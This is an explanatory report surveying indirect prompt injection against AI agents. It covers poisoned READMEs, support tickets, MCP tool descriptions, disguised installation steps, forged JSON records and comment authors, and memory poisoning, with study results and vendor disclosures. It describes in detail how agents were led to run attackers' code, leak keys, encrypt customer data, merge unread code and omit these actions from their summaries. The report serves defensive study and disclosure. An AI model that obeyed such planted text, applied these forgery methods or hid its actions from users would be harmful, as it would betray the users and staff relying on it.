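NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk from a malicious library, which can already run its own code. OpenAI planned no changes, and NVIDIA calls its assessment fair. But the attack also makes the agent submit the harmful change as its own work, with a misleading description.

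An attacker can also hide instructions in a file that has no special authority. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published an attack on agents that check other people's code for security problems. Companies promote their coding agents for this work, which involves reading code not yet known to be safe.

The researchers took a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up map coordinates, and added a few files, including a harmful program that nothing in the library used and a script that appeared to run standard security checks but also started the harmful program. They used the README, the project's introductory document, to recommend running the script. They also included the source code of a harmless program with a matching name, so that an agent inspecting the harmful program would mistake it for the compiled version of that code.

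When asked to security-test the library, the agent read the README, treated the script as part of the job and ran it. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both tools were in an optional mode that runs commands without asking the user if a classifier labels them safe.

A person could have read the whole README without becoming suspicious, because projects often recommend their own test scripts. Claude Code had detected and stopped a cruder attempt, in which the maintainer of jqwik, a software testing tool, added an instruction for AI agents to delete code, although some other agents did not. The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether geopy's code contained any prompt injections, and neither found one.

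Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 sometimes ran the harmful program even after noticing something odd. In some runs Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files did not belong to the original library, and in others Opus 4.8 recognised that the program did not match its supposed source code.

The AI Now Institute told both companies about the attack, although it fell outside their disclosure policies. The Hacker News (2026) reported that no patch was on the way and that nobody was known to have used the attack. It also noted that the agents in the test ran commands directly on the host machine, without a sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can reach).

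The institute's researchers wrote the files for Sonnet 4.6, and the same files worked unchanged on three other models, one of them from a different company, so an attacker may not need to know which model an agent uses. The institute reports repeating the attack "numerous times, with success" but does not say how many attempts it made or how many failed. It also concludes that better models cannot fix the problem, but the experiment alone does not show this. That conclusion depends on the separate argument that language models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data.

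### Tool and API responses

Agents also read whatever their tools return. A tool may query a company's own database or call an API, an interface through which one program requests data from another. The company trusts the system that replies, but a stranger may have written part of the reply. For example, The Hacker News reports that the security company Tenet planted a false bug report in the error-tracking service Sentry, and coding agents that retrieved it ran the attacker's code. Tools can also return the agent's saved notes or messages from other agents, which may contain planted text too.

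Attackers can hide instructions in customer support tickets, because anyone can file one. TrendAI simulated a company whose agent read tickets from a database and replied in comments that the customer could see. Unlike customers, the agent could also read the authentication tokens and API keys in that database, which programs accept as proof of identity. The agent's connection to the database was supposed to be read-only.

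The researchers filed a ticket that read like an internal procedure. The agent followed it, read the stored keys and posted them as a comment on the ticket, where an attacker could collect them. It posted the comment by exploiting a flaw in the connector that let it write to the database after all. Another company, Datadog, had disclosed the flaw in August 2025. Before agents used the connector, an outsider had little means of triggering the flaw, but in this setup filing a ticket was enough.

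The vendor was Docker, whose public library of ready-made software still offered the flawed connector although its developers had retired it in July 2025. The connector had more than 100,000 downloads. TrendAI reported the problem on 28 January 2026, and Docker confirmed it two days later and then removed the connector. This closed one way of writing to the database, but the agent could still read the keys.

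In a second simulation, the agent had permission to write to the database, so the attack didn't need to exploit a flaw. The agent's job was to give each new ticket a priority, and it ran on a schedule with nobody watching. A planted ticket led it to encrypt the email addresses of all the company's customers, which would stop them logging in or resetting their passwords. It then set the ticket's priority as usual. Its only message to staff was about the priority, partly because it had instructions not to explain its database operations.

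TrendAI needed seven versions of the ticket before the attack worked reliably, and reproduced it with six models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Anyone on the support staff could have read the ticket, but the agent read it first.

An attacker who provides the tool itself can reach the agent before it calls any tool. Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, led by Anthropic, for connecting models to tools and data. When a user connects an agent to an MCP server that someone else runs, the agent receives a description of each tool the server offers. These descriptions, which the developer may never have seen, enter the context alongside the developer's instructions.

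Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated the risk on Cursor with a tool that only added two numbers. The tool's description included instructions to read private files on the user's computer, including a key for logging in to other machines, and to pass their contents to the tool along with the numbers. Cursor required the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed a simplified version that left out the key, so the user would have believed she was approving only the addition.

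In a second experiment, the attack worked without the agent calling the malicious tool. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that sent email and a malicious one that again offered addition. The description of the addition tool contained false information about how the email tool worked. When the user asked Cursor to send a message, it used the trusted tool but sent the message to the attacker instead of the recipient the user had named. The agent's account of what it had done showed the wrong address only in the details of the tool call.

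Both experiments are single demonstrations on early-2025 models, and Invariant Labs gives neither a success rate nor any response from Cursor. Its more lasting point may be that some programs ask users to approve a tool when they install it, but whoever runs the server can change the tool's description afterwards. The programmer Simon Willison called such changes, and one server's interference with another's tools, "a huge issue" because language models will trust any text that sounds convincing.

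Invariant Labs recommends that programs show users the full description and compare it with a stored checksum, a short code calculated from the text, before each use. A checksum reveals any later change, but a description that was malicious when the user approved it would still pass the check.

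## How harmful requests are made to resemble ordinary work

White text on a white page hides a request from people, but the model still reads it and may recognise it as an attack. An attacker can instead make the request look like ordinary work, so that neither a person nor a model detects anything odd. Such text can appear in plain view, as in the AI Now Institute's altered README for geopy.

The disguise is most complete when the requested action is part of the agent's current task, uses tools the agent already has, and appears in text that resembles the material around it. The plant seller who presents his offer as a deadline meets all three conditions, because the assistant lists deadlines anyway. *PARSE* (2026) describes a variety called domain-camouflaged injection, in which the attacker uses the vocabulary of a particular profession.

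### Changing the result of a task

*Beyond Instruction Override* uses the term "task tampering" for attacks that leave the user's task in place but change its result. In one case, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The user has told it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which allows $899.99, but the buyer submits evidence supporting $1,074.99. An agent that refunds the larger amount still does the assigned task with the right tool, and only the amount is wrong.

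The buyer could ask for the larger sum outright, or he could misstate the refund policy, the amounts the system can process, the total already authorised, the consequences of paying less, or the meaning of the recorded figure. The researchers wrote 90 such cases, and within each one they kept the harmful result the same and varied only the justification. Across five models with no added defence, outright requests succeeded 15.0 percent of the time, compared with 21.2 percent for false rules, 19.0 percent for false limits on the available actions, and 18.6 percent for false statements about the current situation. False claims about consequences or about what the figure meant succeeded slightly less often than outright requests.

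The researchers also looked at how two models explained their resistance. When resisting an outright request, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the text manipulative 69.2 percent of the time and GLM-5 37.5 percent. Both did this less often for every other kind of justification. Defences that check tool calls against the task had little evidence of an attack, because the tool was the expected one. The two defences the researchers examined blocked at most 9.7 percent of the harmful calls.

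The inflated refund counts as an attack because the user had specified that the refund should be based on the order record. If the user had only asked what reason the buyer gave, a false account of the damage would be ordinary misinformation, since the buyer is the proper source for his own reasons. Without a rule about which source to rely on for what, it can be unclear whether an agent has done anything wrong.

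In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested instructions planted in skills, which are packages of guidance that users install to teach an agent a new job. Some of the instructions were plainly harmful, such as deleting all the user's files. Others, such as backing up each document to an outside server, could be legitimate in one organisation and a data leak in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 8.5 percent of the plainly harmful instructions and 41 percent of the context-dependent ones.

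Schmotz and colleagues call the second figure ambiguous because nothing had told the agent whether such backups were allowed, so the gap is weaker evidence for disguise than it looks. They repeated the test with a policy that forbade the action. Attacks generally succeeded less often, but the models still clearly failed in some cases by carrying out the forbidden instructions.

### Installation instructions that leak private data

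An installation guide tells its reader what to do, so one more instruction attracts little attention. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 500 README files from public software projects in five programming languages. They added an instruction to each to send a private file from the user's computer to an outside server. They then had Anthropic's computer-use agent, running the early-2025 model Claude Sonnet 3.7, follow the guides. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the private data left the computer. Each main test used three random samples of 200 files.

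They varied the instruction in three ways:

- The wording was a direct instruction, a suggestion, a request on behalf of a team, or a statement of company policy.
- The instruction stood in the README itself or in a document between one and five links away.
- The agent had to run a system command, use an application such as an online document service, or send an email.

The attack succeeded up to 85 percent of the time. Direct instructions worked best, suggestions led to more refusals, and team requests and company policy fell in between. Moving the instruction to a linked document raised the success rate at first, but the rate fell again when the instruction was more than two links away. The programming language and the instruction's position in the file made little difference.

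The agent carried out some actions far more often than others. It copied the file to another computer by system command in 34 of 42 attempts and uploaded it through an application in 31, but emailed it in only 8. Kao and colleagues made seven attempts for each action at each link depth, which is too few to compare individual combinations.

Kao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat email as risky without recognising the same risk in file operations. The rise in refusals when the instruction involved email supports this. But installation guides are full of commands and seldom ask the reader to email anyone, so the agent may have refused because the email instruction fitted its surroundings less well. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The agent shared the uploaded file with someone through the application as often as it uploaded it, so involving another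 person was not enough to deter it.

Other models showed the same tendency. In a simulation with 150 runs per model, four models called a function that would have leaked data in 46 to 79 percent of runs. Another agent, OpenDevin, found the private file and issued the command to send it, but its sandbox blocked the connection.

Kao and colleagues also asked 15 people at a European university to review three READMEs each and mark sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing. Some complained about grammar or odd phrasing, but none identified the planted instructions as suspicious. The reviewers were editing for clarity, so developers who were looking for an attack might have done better.

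### II-Bench and actions that look harmless

An attacker can also choose actions that seem too minor to question. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Invisible Ink Threats* that individual actions by an agent, such as subscribing to a post or installing an extra package, can be indistinguishable from normal work. Their benchmark, II-Bench, tests this on agents that operate a whole computer.

The 444 cases come from 111 combinations of an ordinary task and an attacker's goal. Each combination has four versions, because the user's request is either loose or sets out the steps, and the attacker's text is either prose or code. The user wants to install some software, and the agent looks for guidance on a copy of a forum, a file-sharing service or a chat platform. The attacker plants text there to make the agent interact with pages or posts, send out the contents of local files, or download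 something.

The agent starts on the page that contains the attack, so it cannot miss the attack by navigating poorly. An attack counts as successful if the agent shows that it intends to carry out the harmful step, even if it never finishes. The rates below are therefore higher than the share of attacks the agent would have completed.

| Model | Success with loose requests | Success with specific requests |
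|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.5% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 82.0% | 57.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 45.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 65.3% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.4% | 45.9% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 57.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.8% | 36.9% |

Requests to download something succeeded 63.2 percent of the time, and requests to interact with pages and posts succeeded 31.2 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues explain the gap by saying that a download blends into an installation task, while starring a project or subscribing to a post does not. But requests to send out file contents succeeded 61.2 percent of the time, and installing software does not require that. Some of the files also held account credentials, so sending them out is hard to call harmless.

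The setting also seems to have mattered. When requests were specific, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never sent file contents on the forum, but they did so in at least 70 percent of cases on the chat platform, where a simulated expert made the request in conversation. This suggests that the caution Kao and colleagues saw with email does not extend to every way of sharing data.

The evidence that single actions look normal is indirect. In a further test, four of the models could ask a novice user, simulated by a language model, whether to proceed. The simulated user approved 54.5 to 83.3 percent of the requests, depending on the model and platform. Three people without expertise answered the same questions and approved 68.5 to 77.1 percent. Attacks succeeded more often when the agent could ask. For GPT-5.1 on the forum, the success rate rose from 21.2 to 42.4 percent. The researchers had chosen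 combinations of model and platform where attacks had succeeded relatively rarely, so chance may account for part of the increase.

These approval rates are hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the same people approve legitimate requests. A direct test would mix planted and legitimate actions and measure whether reviewers could tell them apart. The agents also asked for confirmation in 36.4 to 75.8 percent of cases, so they often detected something unusual. They may have been reacting to the planted text, because II-Bench disguises the requested action but opens the text that requests it with a warning in capital letters.

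### Blunt commands and optional suggestions

Some models now refuse blunt commands almost every time. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) tried commands that claimed authority or urgency on Claude Haiku 4.5. None succeeded in 100 runs, partly because the model called few tools and so did not always encounter the command. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most known attempts to make ChatGPT leak information fail because the model refuses.

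However, models often fail to refuse. Schmotz and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash carried out 62.2 percent of their plainly harmful instructions and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini carried out 68.3 percent. Promises of reward and threats of punishment were also among the more successful tactics in the public competition. Rashidi found that an open order to adopt a new role worked on the older GPT-4o-mini in 15 of 20 runs, while a plain note asking for the same action worked in only 5.

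A disguised request can also fail because its wording is too gentle. Kao and colleagues found in their agent's logs that it tended to recognise suggestions as optional and skip them. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly with five browsing agents, all running GPT-4o. Each agent had to register a user for a course, and the researchers varied the text that introduced a harmful extra step at the end of the form.

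| How the text presented the extra step | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| As part of registering for the course | 78.4% |
| As optional | 65.0% |
| With no introduction | 55.0% |
| As part of registering for a different course | 48.4% |

Calling the step optional lowered the attack's success rate by 13 points compared with presenting it as necessary, but still worked better than no introduction. The agents took the harmful step more than half the time without any persuasion, probably because filling in a form usually means following its instructions.

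A direct instruction can therefore be inconspicuous. The most successful wording in Kao and colleagues' study was a command, but it appeared in a document where commands would be normal. In both experiments, attacks succeeded less often when the wording gave the agent a reason to skip the step by making it optional or part of another task.

### What the user sees afterwards

After an agent has acted on a hidden command, the user may still discover the attack. The attack is concealed if nothing the agent reports to the user reveals it. Concealment is separate from disguise, which affects whether the agent acts at all.

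Most users read only the agent's final answer. The model writes this answer as a summary, with the planted text still in its context, and can leave out the harmful action or invent an innocent reason for it. Many products keep a full record of the agent's tool calls, but *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes these records as too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Reading them all would also remove much of the benefit of delegating the task.

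An attack can succeed and still be visible to the user. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) divides successful attacks into covert ones, which leave no trace in the final answer, and overt ones, which the answer reveals. One existing attack succeeded against Llama 3.3 70B in 32.1 percent of 949 cases but was covert in only 2.6 percent. Another succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash in 41.8 percent and was covert in 34.7 percent. These are older models, and a language model judged most of the answers, but the difference is large enough to show that a success rate alone is a poor guide to what users would notice.

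Disclosure also helps only if the user recognises the problem. If an agent mentions that it changed a password while answering a question about spending, the user has an obvious reason to worry. But if it reports a refund of $1,074.99, a user who does not remember the amount in the order record will see only that the task was completed.

### The comparison with social engineering

Criminals often get passwords or money by deceiving people instead of breaking into computers, which is called social engineering. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a form of social engineering specific to conversational AI. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that the most effective attacks it saw in the real world increasingly resembled social engineering. It gave the example of an email that outside researchers reported in 2025, which read like a follow-up to an office project. The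 attack worked half the time in tests with one user request.

OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, and her employer cannot expect her to catch every lie, so it limits how much she can refund. Filters that try to recognise malicious text face the same problem, because they have to detect lies, often without the facts needed to check them.

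The comparison explains several of the results well. The buyer who invents a refund policy is lying, and a human worker might believe him too. Claims of authority affect agents as they affect people. When Wu and colleagues removed words such as "official" and "government" from pages that imitated trusted organisations, the average attack success rate fell by 14.3 percent. *AgentPhishing* (2026) found that email agents could do well against existing phishing messages and still comply with messages that an attacker had refined using the agents' responses.

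Scammers commonly hurry their victims, but urgency was the least effective of the five kinds of persuasion that Wu and colleagues tested on agents, at 62.6 percent. Requests presented as the next step in the task were the most effective, at 76.0 percent. The low result for urgency is only a hint that agents and people have different weak points, because its effect ranged from 43 to 83 percent between agents and the researchers did not test people on the same pages. One deceptive page can also mislead thousands of copies of an agent in the same way, as Wu and colleagues point out, whereas a scam that fools one employee may not fool the next.

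In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was unlikely ever to be fully solved (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls this comparison misleading. It argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, which training can reduce, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models that only the developer can fix. It therefore sees the comparison as shifting responsibility onto users.

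The objection is strongest where a model makes a mistake that a person would not. An office clerk would not mistake a stranger's letter for an order from her manager just because of its style, but a model can, and forged metadata can also mislead it about who wrote a message. The objection is weaker where the text deceives through what it says. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still have to decide whether the buyer's refund policy was real.

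OpenAI's practical advice, which does not depend on the comparison, is to limit the harm a deceived agent can do, much as an employer limits the refunds staff can give. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion by considering the technical flaw that The Decoder emphasises.

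## How false data is made to look like trusted records

When a buyer invents a refund policy, the agent can see that the claim comes from the buyer. It can check the claim against the order record, or give it less weight because the buyer stands to profit. Both precautions require the agent to know which text came from the buyer and which from the platform. In agent data injection, the attacker undermines that knowledge by writing text that the model mistakes for part of the platform's own records.

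Choi and colleagues described this attack in July 2026. They defined it formally, demonstrated it on commercial agents and measured how often it works.

### The definition

The definition divides the agent context into instructions (I) and agent data (D). The instructions are the developer's system prompt and the user's request. The agent data is everything the agent generates or retrieves as it works. It consists of trusted data (D_T), which a tool or the agent itself generates by its own logic, and untrusted data (D_U), which an outsider can control. In an email record, D_T includes the sender's address, the message's identifier, the names of all the fields, and the name of the tool that fetched the message.

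The attacker embeds data of his own, D_A, in the untrusted part, which Choi and colleagues write as D_U || D_A. LLM(I, D) stands for the model's output, either a tool call or a final answer, when it receives I and D. An instruction injection succeeds when

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U || D_A)) ≈ LLM(I || D_A, (D_T, D_U))

In words, the model produces almost the same output as if the attacker's text had been part of its instructions. An agent data injection succeeds when

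LLM(I, (D_T, D_U || D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T || D_A, D_U))

Here the model behaves almost as if the attacker's text had been part of the trusted data, and its instructions stay as they were.

The left-hand sides are identical because both attackers write in a field that is open to them. The right-hand sides differ in where the model misplaces the text. A model could separate I from D perfectly and still confuse D_T with D_U, because both are parts of D. The equations don't include how often either mistake happens or how to measure "almost the same output", so they work as definitions rather than predictions.

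Some related attacks fall outside the definition. A model that accepts invented work experience hidden in a résumé has been deceived, but it has correctly attributed the text to the applicant. The definition also assumes that the tools are trustworthy. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) covers attacks where this fails because the attacker writes the tool's description, as Invariant Labs did with its addition tool. Such an attacker already controls a trusted record, so he doesn't need to forge one.

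*SPA* (2026), a proposal for securing agents that work over long periods, describes a broader group of attacks on an agent's data. An agent can carry out exactly the steps the user intended, without reading any malicious instruction, and still send a payment to the attacker's bank account. The wrong account number can come from a forged record or from a false invoice that the agent correctly attributes to its sender, but only the forged record counts as agent data injection.

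### Why a model misreads what a parser reads correctly

Tools usually return results in a structured format, often JSON, which uses punctuation marks to separate each field's name from its value and each record from the next. A stranger's email may contain the same punctuation, so the software that writes the JSON adds a mark to any character that would otherwise end the field early, which is called escaping. A parser follows fixed rules about these marks, so it recovers exactly the fields the software wrote, whatever the stranger typed.

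The model receives the same characters, including any escape characters, as part of one long sequence of tokens. It has learned from many examples what a record looks like, and it uses this to infer where each one starts and ends. No rule forces it to treat an escaped character as ordinary text, so if a passage in the body of an email looks enough like a new record, the model may read it as one.

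Choi and colleagues call the technique probabilistic delimiter injection. A delimiter is a mark that separates one piece of data from another, and the model treats an imitation as real only some of the time. An SQL injection, by contrast, needs the exact character that the database's parser treats as a boundary, so a programmer knows exactly what to block.

To test how closely a forgery must match the real format, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 forged JSON records with several kinds of punctuation, some of it unrelated to JSON's own. A parser would have treated all of it as ordinary text. The forgeries succeeded 35.8 to 43.3 percent of the time, so the choice of punctuation made little difference.

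The overall shape of the forgery mattered more. Across six models, complete false records succeeded 31.3 to 43.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.8 to 20.0 percent for loose fields that did not form a record. The models seem to treat text as a record when it generally resembles other records. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a message's style could outweigh its label.

The browser agents that Choi and colleagues examined did not escape a web page's text when they condensed the page into a list of elements. An attacker could therefore copy the real layout exactly, and GPT-5.2 accepted every such copy. It accepted inexact copies 20.0 to 53.3 percent of the time. A parser working only from the condensed list would presumably have accepted an exact copy too, so part of the fault lies with ordinary software that left out a standard precaution. Escaping the text would probably help,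 but the results for inexact copies suggest that it would not be enough.

### One email read as two

The main example in Choi and colleagues' paper is an email agent, and the plant seller's forged recommendation can illustrate the same attack. The mail service returns one record, which lists the seller's address as the sender. After the offer, the email's body continues with text formatted like a second record, which lists the office worker's colleague as the sender.

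A conventional program would read this as one email with a strange body, but the model reads it as two, one from the seller and one from the colleague. The second email exists only in the model's reading of the first. The seller has not broken into the colleague's account or changed anything the mail service recorded, and his own address is still at the top of the real message.

The assistant still completes the worker's task. It makes only the tool call her request required, and the email contains no commands to the assistant, so a check for unexpected calls or hidden commands would find nothing. The only error is that the summary attaches the wrong name to the recommendation.

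Choi and colleagues produced this confusion in ChatGPT and Claude when each had access to email. Both named the forged sender when asked who had sent a message. The researchers also tried the attack on Slack, a workplace chat service, where an ordinary channel member posted a message containing a forged message that appeared to come from the channel's administrator. When the user asked Claude Code to summarise the channel, it attributed the sensitive content to the administrator.

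A false attribution does more damage when the user has told the agent to act on what a particular person says, because forging that person's name is then enough to get a command carried out. Many users would think of such an instruction as a precaution, since it excludes commands from strangers.

### Three forged items

Choi and colleagues' three main demonstrations each forged a different item that agents rely on.

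| Forged item | What the user asked for | What the agent did | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier of an element on a web page | A summary of product reviews | Clicked the purchase button | Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser |
| Author and role on a comment | The fix that the project's maintainer suggested | Ran a stranger's command | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |
| Record of an earlier tool call | A review of a proposed code change, and a merge if it was good | Merged code it had not read | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |

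**Page elements.** In this attack, a product review imitated a harmless button but used the purchase button's identifier. To carry out the model's click, the agent's software looked up that identifier in a private table that the model never sees, and found the purchase button. Both the table and the page were correct throughout.

Antigravity also located elements by their screen coordinates, and false coordinates made it click wherever the attacker chose. The consequences depend on what the agent can access. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* points out that Anthropic's browser agent is always logged in to whatever the user is logged in to. A click on a purchase button can therefore place a real order. Choi and colleagues compare the attack to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a program in a web page and visitors' browsers run it. In this case, the attacker only needs to post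 a product review, which anyone with an ordinary account can do.

**Comment authors.** A developer who hits an error often finds it already discussed on the project's public page, where anyone can suggest a fix. She can protect herself by telling the agent to apply only the fix suggested by the maintainer, the person responsible for the project. This worked in ordinary use. The agents checked who had written each comment and generally refused to run commands from strangers.

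The attacker posted a comment that contained a second, forged comment with a maintainer's name and role. The agents took it as the maintainer's advice and ran the command on the developer's machine once she approved it. The forgery worked whether the tools that fetched the comments returned JSON or plain text.

This case shows that agent data injection can involve a command. The developer had told the model to follow the maintainer's commands, and the model mistook a stranger's command for one of them. It did not mistake the command for part of the developer's request. In Weng and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to do what Alice says. This setup has the same weakness, because the agent needs to know which messages are really from Alice.

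**Past tool calls.** An outsider who proposes a change to a project submits the new code and a written description of it, which an agent fetches separately. In this attack, the description contained a fake record of the agent's own work, which showed that the agent had already fetched the code and found a harmless change. The agent concluded that it had finished its review and merged the real code, which was malicious. In the demonstration on Claude Code, the fake record described a change that made a login page hide passwords as users typed them, while the real change added a script to that page.

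A forged tool call gives the attacker more freedom than a forged name or identifier, because he can invent any result the agent might have obtained. Choi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could show a shopping agent price comparisons it never made, although they did not test this. A developer would notice the attack if she read the code herself, but she has asked the agent to review it for her.

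The researchers reported the vulnerabilities to all the vendors before submitting their paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. The paper does not say whether any of them changed a product as a result. It also gives no success rates for these demonstrations, so they show that the attacks can work on real products but not how reliably.

### Success rates without added defences

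Choi and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded in two controlled tests. In the simpler one, they left out the agent and asked a model questions about a tool's response, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar contained. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the attacker's data. Of the 157 cases, 112 used JSON and 45 used web page data.

| Model | Attack success rate, JSON | Attack success rate, web page data |
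|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |

These percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 67 JSON attacks and 15 web attacks, with one attempt at each, so apparently only some of the 157 cases included an attack. If so, the best and worst models on JSON were only eight cases apart, and that is little reason to prefer one model to another. There were very few web cases, but the difference between 5 and 15 successes out of 15 is too large to attribute to chance. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro resisted the web attacks better than their makers' smaller models did, whereas GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5 mini.

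Without an attack, the models answered 81.2 to 84.8 percent of the JSON questions and at least 97.8 percent of the web questions correctly. They made ordinary mistakes on JSON fairly often, but a model that miscounts or picks the wrong line will seldom give the attacker's answer by chance.

The other test used a complete agent. Choi and colleagues took 96 user tasks from *AgentDojo* and converted the tool responses to JSON, which they consider more typical of real agents. They wrote 108 agent data injections and, for comparison, ran the benchmark's 935 existing instruction injections. The agent used GPT-5.2 with no defences beyond the model's own training, and completed 86.5 percent of its tasks when it was not under attack.

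Agent data injections succeeded 49.1 percent of the time (consistent with 53 of 108 attempts), while instruction injections succeeded 0.2 percent of the time (consistent with 2 of 935). Choi and colleagues attribute the low rate for instruction injections to training that teaches models to separate instructions from data. They then added defences, but all but one still let through more than a fifth of the agent data injections.

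The contrast between 49.1 and 0.2 percent probably exaggerates how much harder it is to resist a forged record than a planted instruction. *AgentDojo* was published in 2024, more than a year before GPT-5.2 came out, so developers had time to train against its attacks. The 108 new attacks were unfamiliar to the model, and their writers knew the format of its data. Instruction injections written with similar care have succeeded much more often than 0.2 percent of the time, as Schmotz and colleagues' tests with planted skills show. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that a model can learn to resist a well-known set of planted instructions without learning to resist forged records.

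The 49.1 percent average also combines very different kinds of harm. In some cases the attacker added a false item to a list, such as an extra transaction, and the agent included it in a total. A wrong total can matter a great deal, but it differs from running a stranger's program. Of the 108 attacks, 55 took place in the simulated office and only 9 in the simulated bank, so the average is a weak guide to how an agent would handle payments.

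### Knowledge of the format, and newer models

These attacks require knowledge of how the agent's data is laid out. Choi and colleagues examined 13 combinations of product and format. In eight of them, outsiders can run or inspect the software that produces the layout. The other five layouts are harder to learn because they exist only on the company's servers. The researchers recovered those too, but an attacker could not count on doing so.

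Forged tool calls give the attacker the most freedom, but their layouts all belong to the group that is harder to obtain. The forged comments and page elements need only layouts from the easier group. The attacker may not need every detail, since inexact punctuation worked well, but he would still need a good idea of the overall layout, because loose fields did much worse than complete records.

The test data was partly artificial. Most of the JSON came from real services such as GitHub and Google Workspace, with personal information removed, but the researchers wrote one of its six kinds, the paper reviews, themselves. They also generated all the web page data in Nanobrowser's format. Real pages are longer and messier, which might distract a model from a forged element or make the forgery harder to notice, but the tests cannot show which.

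The six models date from late 2025. In *Agent Data Injection*, a short post on the research group's website, Choi reports that the attack on Claude in Chrome still worked with the latest models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Its predecessor Opus 4.5 was one of the two most resistant models in the web test, so later training evidently did not remove the weakness. The post gives no success rate, so it is unclear whether the attack became harder.

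No vendor appears to have announced a fix, and no independent group appears to have published a replication. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, lists the attack in its public database and notes that the researchers released their synthetic benchmarks but not working attacks on real products. Anyone can therefore rerun the measurements on a new model, but they would have to rebuild the product demonstrations to check them.

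Another team found a similar weakness with a different kind of forgery. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested an agent that managed files and kept notes in memory. One genuine note told it to preserve the files. The researchers added a note that called for deleting them and carried a forged label of higher authority. The agent called the deletion tool in all 150 trials across GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the forged note, the three models called it in 0, 36 and 62 percent of trials, respectively.

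The set-up favoured the attacker, because the system prompt told the agent to follow the most authoritative instructions and did not forbid deletion. The forged note also contained an instruction, so the case combines both kinds of indirect prompt injection. When asked to inspect their context, models could tell that the claim of authority was forged. An agent that can recognise a forgery when asked will evidently not always check for one before it acts.

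## How planted text persists in memory and passes between agents

An agent's own notes count as trusted data because the agent writes them. A stranger therefore doesn't need to forge a note if he can get the agent to write a false one. Suppose the plant seller's email falsely describes him as the company's regular supplier, and the assistant saves this as a fact about the company. The note may not record that the claim came from the seller. Two months later, when the office worker asks for flowers for a reception, the assistant orders them from the plant seller because its memory lists him as the regular supplier.

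Security researchers call this memory poisoning. A stranger's claim can similarly gain credibility when one agent repeats it to another, because the second agent sees only that the claim came from an agent it works with.

### What an agent saves and when it reads it back

A model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. The software around it stores memories and later adds some of them to the agent's context. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into writing, retrieval and use.

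In ChatGPT and Claude, the model selects what to save and calls a memory tool to store it. In other designs, such as Mem0, a separate program processes the conversation and selects what to keep. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes agents that store whole messages, summaries, extracted facts or records of steps that worked before.

When a new request arrives, some software puts every stored memory into the model's context. Other software adds only the memories closest in meaning to the request, or those a second model chooses. The model then reads these memories along with the request, and they may or may not affect what it does.

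A planted memory has to get through all three steps, and the attacker is absent for the last two. The later task can be unrelated to the document the agent originally read, as long as it touches on the memory's subject.

The delay makes the cause hard to trace. By the time someone investigates the flower order, the worker may have deleted the email. The investigator would find a harmless request, an ordinary tool call and a note in the assistant's own words. Louck's *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering, because the agent's summary removes the sign that the information came from outside.

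Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, measured how much this hinders a clean-up. She ran a simulated back-office assistant through 60 sessions, then tried to delete everything it had learned from the malicious documents. When the notes recorded no source, 67 to 93 percent of the planted items the assistant had saved remained, depending on the model.

### How often agents store planted text and act on it

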